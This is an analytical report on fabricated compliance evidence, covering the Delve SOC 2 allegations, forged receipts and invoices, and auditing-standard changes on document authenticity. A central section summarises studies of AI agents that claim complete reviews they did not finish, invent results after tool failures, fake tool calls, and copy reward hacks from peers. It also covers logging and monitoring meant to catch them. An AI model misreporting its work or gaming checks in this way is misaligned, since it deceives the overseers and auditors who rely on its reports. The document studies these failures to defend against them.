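Some drafts also contained the auditor's opinion, the tests and their results before the client had supplied anything. Delve highlighted in yellow the parts a client had to complete (a signature, a short company description, a network diagram and an organisation chart), and in several of these drafts they were still blank. Trial entries in the spreadsheet, with company names such as "sdf", had also produced reports. Some retellings have exaggerated this detail. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a blog post from a company that sells whistleblowing software, places the gibberish in 259 unrelated companies, whereas the accusers describe it only in trial entries.

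The standard results described a sample of new contractors and evidence of daily backups, but the accusers knew that their company had no contractors and did not make daily backups. If no auditor ran these tests, the results are fabricated records too, and they are the only ones customers normally see.

Delve also hosted public "trust pages" on which clients advertised their security, and a client could publish its page before doing any work. Of 322 pages that covered only SOC 2, 321 listed the same 51 controls. These included access reviews, which DeepDelver counts among the controls that existed only on the page.

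### Delve's defence

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* argues mainly that Delve and the auditors have separate roles: Delve collects information and gives the customer a draft report to edit, then licensed auditors independently test the controls and issue the final report. Customers can choose their own auditor or take one from Delve's network. Delve attributes the similar wording to standard sets of controls and to the auditors' templates. It calls the board minutes and policies starting points that customers must review and change, and says other platforms offer the same.

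Shared templates would explain why the system descriptions and lists of controls look alike, and a blank form for minutes is an ordinary business tool. But templates do not explain the test results. By Delve's own account, the customer receives the draft before the auditors do their testing, so a draft that already includes "no exceptions noted" reports a result before the test has been done. If the auditors wrote that template, they share more of the blame, but the result still has no testing to support it.

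Delve's accusers compared leaked drafts with the final reports that clients later published, anticipating the defence that auditors correct the drafts after testing. For one client, Ziina, they found that the only difference was the audit firm's digital signature, and they say the same of the other companies in the spreadsheet. Anyone with both versions of a report can repeat this comparison, which makes it more useful than either side's description of the process.

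Delve's second statement was more conciliatory. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers for the "inconveniences" and conceded that the company had grown too fast to meet its own standard. He said Delve would remove some audit firms from its network, stop any automation that touched audit workflows, and offer every active customer a free re-audit and penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into its systems). In December he had assured clients that the leak did not affect the validity of their reports. The offer of re-audits fits poorly with that assurance, though a company might make such an offer only to keep worried customers.

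Delve's explanation of the leak also changed, though both versions could be true. In December Kaushik blamed human error for making the document public. By April the company believed that an attacker had bought its product under false pretences, copied internal data and used it in a smear campaign. Kaushik also accuses the group of fabricating claims and taking data out of context, but he describes the leaked spreadsheet as Delve's own audit tracker. The dispute is therefore mainly about how the files got out and what they mean, and much less about whether they are genuine.

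### The role of AI and of the auditors

DeepDelver calls Delve's product "practically devoid of any real AI". It says every client received the same minutes and risks. It also says that more than 100 advertised integrations with other software were just places to upload screenshots, and that only 14 connected to anything. Delve claims more than 120 automated integrations.

Kaushik points out that even Delve's accusers credit its AI with answering about 70% of a security questionnaire that a prospective customer had sent to one of Delve's clients. It did, but many of the answers were false. The tool drew on the client's standard policies, so it said that the client managed its laptops centrally, rehearsed restoring its backups and had undergone 200 hours of penetration testing. None of this was true, although the client had paid for the penetration test. The model repeated false statements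 from a template as facts about the company, without inventing any.

If the allegations are right, the main fabrication needed only copied text, which made it easy to spot. If a platform had used a language model to write different minutes for each client, there would have been no repeated sentences to search for. The odd statistics might still have appeared, since having a model fill in reports one at a time does not ensure that some of them show clients losing customers.

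The allegations against the auditors do not depend on the technology. The accusers say that more than 99% of Delve's clients over the previous six months used one of two audit firms, Accorp for SOC 2 and Gradient for ISO 27001, and that these firms signed whatever Delve prepared. They conclude that both firms operate from India and have only nominal US addresses. Delve describes the firms in its network as independent, accredited and widely used.

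The accusers regard Prescient, a different audit firm, as a serious auditor. It wrote its own tests and conclusions for Lovable, a well-known AI startup. Yet it apparently accepted Delve's standard system description and the same board minutes that other clients had. The accusers assume that Delve misled it. Prescient had issued few reports for Delve clients, so it had less opportunity to notice the repetition. A single set of minutes looks ordinary, and to doubt it an auditor would have had to ask a director about the meeting or compare several clients' files.

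### What happened to Delve and its clients

Y Combinator dropped Delve within weeks. Inc. reports that Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x announced moves to rival platforms. According to the consultancy Development Corporate, the accusers published a second instalment on 28 March with material from a new source, including staff communications and recordings of executives.

Clients had to explain what their reports were worth. Scape, one such client, maintains in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls exist and operate independently of Delve. That may well be true. A worthless report leaves customers with no independent reason to think a company is secure, but it does not show that the company is insecure. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on the certifications may be liable. The accusers'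 own company had lost several deals before the scandal broke, because some prospective customers asked to see the penetration test or the latest risk assessment and it had nothing honest to show them.

The first lawsuits arose from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits contractors to produce training data for AI developers. In late March 2026, attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source software library, and then took data from Mercor. LiteLLM's maker had obtained its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications through Delve. In *White and Beltran v. Mercor*, a proposed class action in federal court in Texas, an amended complaint of 5 April names Delve as a defendant alongside Mercor and LiteLLM's maker. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki's April description of the case, the plaintiffs allege at least 494 fabricated compliance reports, but their claims were unproven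 and no court had found any defendant liable.

Mercor was not a Delve customer, so the plaintiffs have to argue that people relied on LiteLLM's certificates and that this reliance contributed to the harm. The second point looks difficult to prove because the attackers got in with LiteLLM's publishing credentials, which an honest SOC 2 examination might not have prevented either.

Another class action was filed in federal court in northern California on 21 April. Hausfeld, a law firm acting for the plaintiffs, describes it in *Mercor Data Breach* as a case against Mercor and others over the same breach. WeMoral reports that a suit filed in that court on the same day names Delve over "sham security audits", and the two may well be the same case. WeMoral also reports that the peer review body of the AICPA, the American accountants' professional association, has told reviewers to flag identical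 testing across different clients.

The anonymous account therefore remains an accusation, but it contains an unusual amount of checkable detail. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, had not verified the allegations but found them "specific enough to take seriously". That seems reasonable. Others can examine the files behind the claims about duplicated results and early conclusions, while the claims about what Delve's staff knew and intended depend much more on inference.

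### AI-generated receipts and invoices

The figures for AI-made expense receipts come mostly from companies that sell software to catch them. AppZen, which checks expense claims for businesses, told the Financial Times in October 2025 that AI-made receipts accounted for about 14% of the fraudulent documents submitted that September, compared with none a year earlier. Ramp, a corporate card and expenses company, said its new software had flagged more than $1 million of fraudulent invoices in 90 days. In a survey by Medius, another finance software company, about 30% of US and British finance professionals said they had noticed more falsified receipts since OpenAI launched GPT-4o.

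All three companies benefit if employers are worried. AppZen's 14% is a share of the fraud it recognised, so it doesn't show how many receipts overall are fake. Some employees who submitted AI-generated receipts would probably have edited an old receipt or used a template instead, so their use of AI didn't add to the total. The previous year's zero may partly reflect what the software could recognise at the time. The increase is probably real, since image generators became much better at producing legible text during that period, but the figures don't show how much extra fraud AI caused.

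The figures are also compatible with the statement by Rakesh Shaunak of MHA that there has been no widespread increase in falsified client data. An employee who invents a restaurant bill deceives the client, which then passes the bill to its auditor in good faith. One such bill is far too small to matter in a financial audit, but an auditor testing whether managers check receipts before paying claims could count a fake one as proof that they do.

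### Forged documents for lenders and auditors

Most of the larger known cases of forged financial documents have not depended on AI. In October 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported on a lawsuit in which lenders led by HPS Investment Partners, a credit firm owned by BlackRock, sought to recover more than $500 million from a group of telecoms companies they accused of inventing customer invoices to support their borrowing. An HPS employee had noticed that supposed customers were writing from email domains that imitated those of real telecoms firms, and one of the real firms then disowned the messages. A lawyer for the companies' owner disputes the allegations. If they are true, the forgers faked both the invoices and the correspondence that the lenders used to check them.

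Auditors can also be accused of accepting false documents. *Deloitte Cyprus named in leaked documents* (Prickett, 2026) reports an accusation that Deloitte's Cypriot firm signed off on faked documents that let Roman Abramovich, a sanctioned Russian billionaire, conceal around $672 million. As with Delve, the accusation rests on a leak.

The most detailed evidence on AI-forged loan applications is still the experiment by Ren and colleagues. It shows that such forgeries can pass an ordinary document review, but it cannot show how often real borrowers submit them.

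### Photographs offered as proof of work

There are few well-sourced cases of AI-generated photographs being used to fake an inspection or a repair. The closest parallel comes from food delivery, where drivers photograph the order at the door to prove they delivered it. TechCrunch reported in January 2026 that a DoorDash customer in Austin, Texas, had accused a driver of immediately marking an order as delivered and submitting an AI-generated picture of it outside the customer's front door. DoorDash investigated and permanently removed the driver's account.

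The customer could see straight away that there was no food on the doorstep, but a fabrication is much harder for the reader of a maintenance file to detect. A photograph of a replaced fire door in a distant warehouse may go unexamined for a year, and the only people who could contradict it may work for the contractor who supplied it. The lack of known cases is therefore only mildly reassuring.

### What exposed each case

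| Case | Maker of the record and intended reader | What exposed it | AI involvement shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delve (alleged) | Delve and its clients, for auditors and customers | Leaked files, then duplicated text | Little; the accusers describe fixed templates |
| Expense receipts | Employees, for employers | Software analysis of submitted files | Yes, according to software sellers |
| Telecoms invoices (alleged) | Borrowers, for lenders | Email domains, then a reply from a real company | No |
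| Deloitte Cyprus (alleged) | Unclear; an audit firm accepted the documents | Leaked documents | No |
| Delivery photograph (alleged) | A driver, for the customer and DoorDash | The customer looked at the doorstep | Apparently, from the customer's account |

Forensic analysis was the main means of detection only for receipts, which arrive in huge numbers and pass through software that can compare them. Detection in the Delve case required both the leak and the duplication. Before the leak, each client had its own report, but nobody outside Delve and its auditors could see that hundreds of other clients had the same one. In the cases of the telecoms invoices and the delivery photograph, somebody compared the record with a source that its maker did not control.

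No auditor in these cases exposed the fabrication by reading the document closely. This is only weak evidence that close reading misses fabrications, because the sample is small and skewed. When an auditor catches a forgery early, the client may correct the accounts or lose its auditor without any public explanation, whereas leaks and lawsuits make the news. The table also omits any forgeries good enough to have escaped detection.

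## Language models that report work they did not do

In most of the cases above, someone is accused of wanting a false record, but a language model can produce one that nobody wanted. A model summarising the June review may include a sign-off that never happened, and a model asked to do the review itself may return a tidy report of work it only partly did or never started.

A language model can report work it did not do because doing the work and reporting it are separate steps. An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, meaning programs that read a file, query a database or disable an account. At the end it generates a report, and nothing forces the report to match the tool calls. The agent can generate "all 412 accounts reviewed" just as easily whether it read 412 accounts, 200 or none.

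### AI agents that operate controls

If a company gives a routine control such as the June access review to an agent, the agent also writes the log that the auditor reads. The studies described here test agents on calculations, file reviews and database queries, not compliance work, but an access review involves similar steps.

The clearest failure is claiming to have run a calculation that was never run. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science. In one version the model wrote a program, which the researchers' own system then ran, and in the other it worked in prose. The researchers searched the stored answers of eight model set-ups for statements that a computer had already run the calculation and returned a result, and found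 26 candidates. Two automated judges separated claims of a finished run from plans and hand calculations, and agreed on 25 of the 26. Two experts then read the ten records that the judges had classed as fabricated, along with the code and its replayed output, and confirmed all ten.

Eight of the ten cases came from two versions of ClimateGPT, a weak model adapted for climate questions, and the other two came from Qwen-3.6-27B, a small general model. The search found none from frontier models. Ten is a lower bound, because the search recognised only certain wording and did not cover the models' intermediate reasoning. The study therefore shows that models do this, but does not measure how often.

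GPT-5.5, a strong model, showed a milder mismatch on a pollution problem that required a particular set of coefficients. It used a different set but stated that it had used the required one. In an access review, the equivalent would be an agent that compares the accounts with May's list of leavers and reports that it used June's. Such a mismatch is harder to notice than a wholly invented run because the model did real work and produced real output.

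Leaving part of the job undone seems to be far more common. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files, such as a billing service's code, and to report how they had scoped the review. The files fitted within the models' input limits and nothing was broken. The researchers counted a file as covered if even one distinctive line had reached the agent. By this lenient measure, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or left the gap out of its report. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

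If agents that covered every file never reported a gap, a report with no admitted gap has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.804, or about 1.2, which makes it nearly worthless as evidence that the review was complete. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted faults, compared with 32% for runs that covered every file. The researchers made the five tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates should not be applied to all office work; an agent might well read a list of 60 accounts in full.

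Training may be part of the cause. Smyth and colleagues suggest that if graders see only the final report, a model earns as much reward for convincingly claiming to have finished the work as for finishing it, and may earn less for admitting that it did not. They did not test this, but they note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that had rewarded successful-looking attempts.

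Agents also sometimes make up answers when a tool fails. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, introduced faults into the tools of four agents over 2,100 runs. Depending on the model, between 6% and 26% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. The type of fault mattered more than the model. When the system denied permission to read a file, 78% of runs ended with the agent admitting failure. When it returned only part of the data, with no error message, 38% ended in a false answer. In one run, the agent received half the rows and reported total revenue "across all rows" as $32,000, but the true figure was $48,750.

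An account export that stops at row 500 could have the same effect. The agent would check the accounts it had received, find three belonging to people who had left, and record the review as complete, and nobody would check the accounts after row 500. A clerk can make the same mistake with a truncated spreadsheet, but an agent on a compliance platform could make it for every client at once.

### Shortcuts that spread between agents

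The agent doing this quarter's review may also read last quarter's accepted file as an example. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what agents do with each other's work in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, so an honest agent could either fail it or report it. Agents running on GPT-5.6-luna broke the rule 7% of the time when working alone. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% broke it, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

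Correcting the record afterwards helped only partly. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw the cheats still cheated. So a company that discovers a bad June review should keep it for the auditor but remove it from any folder its agents read.

Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. All the experiments involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but every agent followed the rule on the second. We therefore can't be certain how far cheating would spread over a year of compliance work.

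### Models that search documents for the auditor

Auditors are adopting the same technology. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Issues First Guidance on Generative AI in Audit* (2026) names PwC and Deloitte among the firms adopting agentic AI for tasks such as analysing financial statements. Participants in the discussions for IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026) expect agents eventually to coordinate whole audits, with people providing oversight and judgement. Delve's accusers alleged that its reports described tests nobody had done, and a model could accidentally add the same kind of false entry to an honest auditor's file.

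Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted errors in academic papers and asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. Some were misspellings, some reversed a claim (changing "robust" to "fragile"), and some were absurd, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". The model found 3 of 6 errors in single papers, 18 of 30 in two small batches, and 4 of 144 in the largest test, of 48 papers. It also listed errors that appeared in none of the papers, including "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", and gave page numbers and the supposed original text for them.

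The researchers describe this as performance collapsing as batch size grew, but the model received the 48 papers in six batches of eight. It had found 15 of 21 errors in an earlier batch of seven, and one extra paper can hardly explain the difference. The model had to fetch every paper from a web address, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have failed to retrieve them. That explanation would not help an auditor, because the output still looked like a finished review. The study ran each test once, on the free version of a model that predates Gemini 4, so the rates may not apply to current tools.

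Invented errors are a smaller problem than missed ones, because a program can check whether the quoted words appear in the file and discard the finding if they do not. This check cannot recover the 140 errors that the model missed. An auditor could use the researchers' method of planting known errors, adding a few to every batch and rejecting the results for any batch in which the tool misses them.

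Auditors also have to cite the rules a company must follow. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B on the articles of two data protection laws. The models answered from memory and could reply that they were unsure or that no such article existed. When asked which article of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covered a given matter, they were right 94% to 100% of the time. For Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, they gave a false citation 60% to 77% of the time. Asking in Arabic instead of English made little difference.

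In 91% of the false citations across the whole test, the model rated its confidence at 0.8 or higher, so a confidence filter would let most of them through. On answerable Saudi questions, 40% of the wrong citations were to an article within three of the correct one, an error a reviewer is unlikely to notice without opening the law. Usage limits cut the test from 720 planned answers to 372, with only 55 from Gemini. A tool that can look up the law should do much better.

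### The Deloitte review in Australia

The accounting firm Deloitte delivered an assurance report with invented references. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had engaged it in December 2024 for an independent assurance review of the IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. A letter from the Department of Finance shows that DEWR bought the review through a panel for management advice, so Deloitte may not have carried it out under the standards for assurance engagements.

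Deloitte's report for the Australian government, dated July 2025, cited academic papers that do not exist and included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment, according to CFO Dive. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, identified the errors, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. When a journalist passed on an academic's concerns, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) asked Deloitte to respond by the end of the day.

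DEWR published a corrected version in October. The new version disclosed that Deloitte had used tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the original had not mentioned, according to BusinessNow's *Deloitte caught using hallucinating AI in report for Australian Government*. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its A$439,000 fee. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The web page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections in February 2026.

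The invented references suggest that nobody at Deloitte looked up those sources before the firm issued the report, though they do not show that its findings about the IT system were wrong. Rudge could catch the errors because academic papers and court judgments are public. If the tools had invented a test of the system's code, an outside reader would have had no public record to check.

### What the Financial Reporting Council asks of firms

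In March 2026, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, published what it describes as the first guidance on generative and agentic AI from any audit regulator (FRC, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). In *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), the FRC asks firms to consider whether a tool's output may be deficient, whether staff may misuse a sound output, and whether the firm's methods allow uses that fall short of auditing standards. Deficient output includes invented facts, omissions and distortions. The FRC also warns that the model coordinating an agentic system may invent conclusions and attribute them to other parts of the system.

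Firms can reduce the risk of deficient output through tool design, certification, staff training and rules, and human review. Certification means checking that a tool works for a particular use, including on unusual cases. A firm may repeat it when a supplier updates the model. The FRC sets no maximum error rate and leaves the balance between these measures to professional judgement.

One of the FRC's examples is a tool that summarises board minutes. Software first gives each passage a fixed identifier, the model must cite an identifier for everything it includes, and the auditor still reads the minutes. The FRC expects the citation requirement to make the model less likely to invent content. That is plausible here, because a program can check every identifier against the file. The models in Alrajeh's test, by contrast, cited from memory and invented citations.

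In another example, a tool scores sales contracts for risk and the auditor tests the ones with high scores. Nobody reviews each score, so the firm relies on how well the tool did during certification. Parekh and colleagues' results suggest that a tool that does tolerably on ten documents can fail on 48, so certification tests should be as large as the real job.

The guidance covers errors made by the auditor's own tools, and following it would not expose a false document from the client. If given Delve's ready-made minutes, the FRC's first tool could summarise them accurately even though the meeting never took place.

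The IAASB plans non-binding guidance, and participants in its roundtables called human oversight non-negotiable. How much oversight protects an audit depends on what the human sees. Someone who reads only an agent's final report is relying on weak evidence, because statements of this kind had a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 in Smyth and colleagues' tests.

### When one model checks another

The FRC suggests that one model can review another's work, and that even the same model can give a meaningful review if its instructions differ. The benefit depends on how often the reviewer misses the same problems as the drafter. If each overlooks a problem in 10% of files and their errors are independent, both miss the problem in 1% of files. If the reviewer instead overlooks half of the problems that the drafter overlooked, the figure is 5%.

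Language models share errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models, which found that on one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In Ran and colleagues' tests, 27 of 48 runs returned the same wrong value for one problem, so a majority vote would have certified that value.

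Song's own experiment used 30 programs and documents with 150 planted errors. The model that wrote the programs and documents found 42.7% of the errors when it reviewed them twice. One review by that model and one by a leading model from another developer found 56.7%. But this combination did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other developer's model, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than from using a second model. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) found that a model reviewing its own answers rejected 35% of the correct ones. The model made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from another model family.

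A different model can also make things worse. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) counted how many failing programs each reviewer fixed and how many working ones it broke:

| Drafting model | Reviewing model | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Codex GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | Codex GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
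| Codex GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |

Claude was the stronger programmer in this study, and review by the weaker model did more harm than good. An audit firm should therefore choose a reviewer that is capable and different from the drafter. It should also find out which model the client uses, because an audit tool that runs on the same model as the client's agent is more likely to miss what the agent left out.

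### Making an agent's record checkable

An auditor needs to see what the tools returned as well as what the agent wrote about it. Software outside the agent's control should record every tool call and raw reply, and store them where the agent cannot edit them and any later change can be detected. An auditor can then run simple checks on these records. For example, *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) marks a run as fabricated if the log contains no tool output but the final answer reports an action or result from a tool. Smyth and colleagues could measure false claims of a full review only because they had transcripts of what each agent had read.

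The capture has to be separate because agents can falsify transcripts too. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into an incident where agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. Missing raw output can be a problem even when an agent does not mean to falsify anything. Song discarded a run of reviews because an agent had transcribed the results without keeping the originals, and 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files.

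Raw output is useful only if it is complete. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that supervised the agent's steps and checked its answers against the tool output, and false answers fell from 17.3% of runs to 10.8%. But the $32,000 revenue figure would pass such a check because it is the correct sum of the rows the agent received. For an access review, the captured record should include a separate count of the accounts in the database.

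Each claim also needs a link to the specific output that supports it. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced 256 numerical claims in papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A check that only searched the files for the number accepted 87% to 95% of these. Similarly, "three accounts disabled" might be true of the March review but appear in the June report.

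The researchers built a checker that also compares the words around a number with the possible sources. People agreed with the checker on 78 of the 85 claims it certified. It certified only about a quarter of all claims, but most of the others were traceable too. An uncertified claim therefore needs a closer look but is not evidence of fabrication. References are easier to check. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), which describes AI agents for earth science, reports that 7 of 21 references in one session had never appeared in the agent's search results. The developers now compare every reference with what the agent retrieved.

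Finally, the auditor should rerun a random sample of the agent's reviews on saved copies of the original inputs. If 10% of the reviews were fabricated, a random sample of 22 would have a 90% chance of including at least one. For a quarterly control, the auditor could rerun all four reviews from the year. A rerun can differ from the original even if the agent did the work, so the auditor should compare facts that should not vary, such as how many accounts the list contained and which leavers still had access. An ordinary script can match accounts against a list of leavers and will give the same answer every time. The saved inputs still come from the company, so a matching rerun supports the agent's report but does not show that the account list was genuine.

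## What auditing standards say about authenticity

An auditor who reruns an AI agent's access review will get the same result even if somebody made up the account list it used. Auditing standards determine whether the auditor has to question the list's authenticity. International standards have long let auditors assume records are genuine unless something suggests otherwise. The IAASB is withdrawing that assumption in stages, and the PCAOB has added a test for electronic documents that a company received from outside, but neither body requires auditors to search for forgeries.

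### The old principle and its deletion

ISA 240, the international standard on fraud in financial audits, used to allow auditors to accept records and documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. Paragraph A24 of ISA 200, which covers the overall objectives of an audit, contains the same principle. A24 is application material, which explains how to apply a standard's requirements but doesn't add to them.

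The principle lets auditors accept documents as genuine only when they have no reason to suspect them. The case for it is largely practical. If an audit involves 10,000 documents and authenticating one takes 15 minutes, authenticating them all takes 2,500 hours, nearly all of it spent on genuine records. Waiting for signs of forgery was also reasonable as long as most forgeries contained some. Language models make that assumption less reliable, but authenticating every document would still be impractical.

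In March 2025 all 16 members of the IAASB approved a revised ISA 240 without the sentence that let auditors accept records and documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), which its staff wrote, presents the deletion as one of several changes meant to reinforce professional scepticism. The revised standard also drops references to the auditor's past belief in managers' honesty, because the board wants auditors to approach each engagement with a "fresh pair of eyes". The standard requires auditors to stay alert for signs of fraud throughout the audit, and not to design procedures that favour evidence supporting management.

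Some respondents asked the IAASB for a "suspicious mindset" and for stronger verbs such as "challenge" and "question". The board declined because it thought such language would blur the difference between an ordinary audit and a forensic one.

The revised standard applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. For companies whose financial year is the calendar year, it first applies to the 2027 audit, so auditors will issue the first opinions under it in early 2028.

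### What gives an auditor reason to doubt

Paragraph 22 of the IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* still requires auditors to investigate further if conditions they identify during the audit make them believe that a record may not be authentic, or that someone has changed a document's terms without telling them. The application material adds that auditors need not perform procedures specifically designed to find such conditions.

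It also describes authenticity. The auditor may consider whether the stated source generated or provided the information, whether it had the authority to do so, and whether anyone has inappropriately altered the information since. This is a narrower question than whether the record is true. A manager who signs off the June access review without doing it has produced an authentic record, because the manager is the stated source and had authority to sign, and nobody changed the file afterwards. The ready-made board minutes that Delve's accusers describe would arguably be authentic too, once the company had adopted them as its own. Auditors have other duties that bear on records like these, including duties about fraud and the reliability of information, but paragraph 22 does not directly address them.

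The IAASB gives ten examples of conditions that might raise doubt about a document's authenticity. Some concern appearance, such as an unexpected logo or address, or fonts that differ from other documents from the same source. Others concern content, such as missing information, unusual prices, or facts that do not fit what the auditor knows of the business. The rest include duplicated or out-of-sequence serial numbers, a change of signatory, and an electronic file last edited after it was supposedly finalised.

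A forger with a language model can remove many of the visual signs, especially with a genuine example to copy. Serial numbers are harder to fake because the forger has to know which numbers the real vendor has used. Facts that clash with the auditor's knowledge of the business are probably the hardest sign to remove, but only an auditor who knows the business well would notice them. If auditors noticed problems at the same rate as the experienced reviewers in Ren and colleagues' loan experiment, they would investigate about one forged file in ten under paragraph 22.

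An auditor who doubts a record's authenticity can ask management or others at the company, confirm directly with the third party, bring in an expert, or use software that tests authenticity. These options differ greatly in strength. Someone asked at the company may be the person who forged the record, whereas a vendor's reply that it has never heard of the invoice settles the matter. If the record turns out not to be authentic, the auditor may conclude that the circumstances indicate fraud. In that case, the auditor must carry out the standard's further procedures for suspected fraud.

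### Firms against regulators

The IAASB received 89 responses to its 2024 draft of the fraud standard, and respondents disagreed sharply about the deletion. Accounting firms and professional bodies called the principle foundational and wanted it restored. They feared that readers would interpret the deletion and the new application material as imposing a wider duty to establish that records are authentic. Audit regulators mostly supported the deletion and wanted the IAASB to remove the matching words from ISA 200 as well.

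The IAASB kept the deletion but gave the firms most of what they wanted by stating that auditors have no duty to design procedures to find inauthentic records. It left ISA 200 to the team already revising the standard on audit evidence. The deletion therefore changes the tone of the fraud standard more than the work auditors must do. The IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised) Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) also presents the deletion as a matter of attitude, describing it as the removal of language that could undermine scepticism.

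The firms had a real concern, because inspectors and courts often judge an auditor's work after a fraud has come to light, when the forged document looks obviously suspicious. An explicit right to accept documents as genuine gives auditors some protection against that hindsight. But the regulators were right that the outcome is inconsistent. For several years, auditors will work under a fraud standard that has dropped the assumption that documents are genuine and a general standard that keeps it, so an auditor who accepted a forged bank letter could still cite paragraph A24 of the general standard.

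The Public Interest Oversight Board (PIOB), which oversees the IAASB, agreed with the regulators. In a list of concerns about the IAASB's projects, the PIOB (2026) noted that auditors had failed to deal with falsified documents in several major scandals, and that people now expect audits to include some procedures for this risk. It welcomed the plan to replace the sentence in ISA 200 with wording under which auditors would be expected to do some work on authenticity.

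### The 2026 draft on audit evidence

The replacement is part of the draft of ISA 500, the standard on audit evidence, that the IAASB published in August. Auditors currently have to consider whether information is relevant and reliable. Under the draft they would have to evaluate it, according to the AUASB, taking into account its source and whichever attributes of reliability matter for the procedure. The draft names five attributes. Applied to the June access review, they might raise these questions:

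| Attribute | Question about the June review |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Did the three accounts marked for removal really belong to people who no longer needed them? |
| Completeness | Did the list include every account on the database? |
| Authenticity | Did the named managers sign this file, and has anyone changed it since? |
| Absence of bias | Did any manager approve their own access? |
| Credibility | Were the reviewers competent, and are they people the auditor has reason to trust? |

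The list partly makes up for how narrow authenticity is. The manager who signed without looking would pass the third question but might well fail the first if the auditor checked the accounts against an independent source. The AUASB stresses that the list is not a checklist, and auditors would judge which attributes are significant. For information produced by the audited party, the draft keeps the existing focus on accuracy and completeness. It also clarifies that this category includes outside information that the company has processed or brought into its own systems.

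Paragraph 13 of the draft is new and probably matters most. It would require the auditor to obtain evidence about reliability, either by testing the controls that protect it or by performing other procedures. For the June review, the auditor might test who can create or edit files on the compliance platform, or compare the review with the database's history of disabled accounts.

These options would be equally acceptable under the draft but can differ a good deal in strength. An auditor often tests a control by inspecting records of it, and those records may come from the same people who produced the access review. A company that can fabricate a review can also fabricate a quarterly sign-off that nobody has tampered with the reviews. The database history avoids this problem if the compliance team cannot edit it.

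The draft also includes a sentence to reassure firms that auditors need not consider the authenticity of every record. The AUASB (2026) noted in papers for its March meeting that an earlier version had dropped this sentence, but the August version includes it. It looks like a concession to the firms, but it is also sensible given the 2,500 hours in the example above. Under the draft, which records to consider depends on the purpose of the procedure, so an auditor who follows it carefully would spend the most effort on the few records that matter most.

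A less careful auditor could comply with the draft while doing little work. The IAASB decided not to add specific documentation requirements to it, so an inspector who finds no work on authenticity in the file may struggle to tell whether the auditor judged the issue insignificant or never considered it. The general rules on audit documentation still apply, but how much they require the auditor to write down is open to argument.

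In *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026), New Zealand's standard-setter, the XRB, expects the proposals to add work to some audits, where auditors have to obtain evidence about reliability or document more of their judgements. It also expects proportionately higher costs for small firms, which have fewer specialists in methods and technology.

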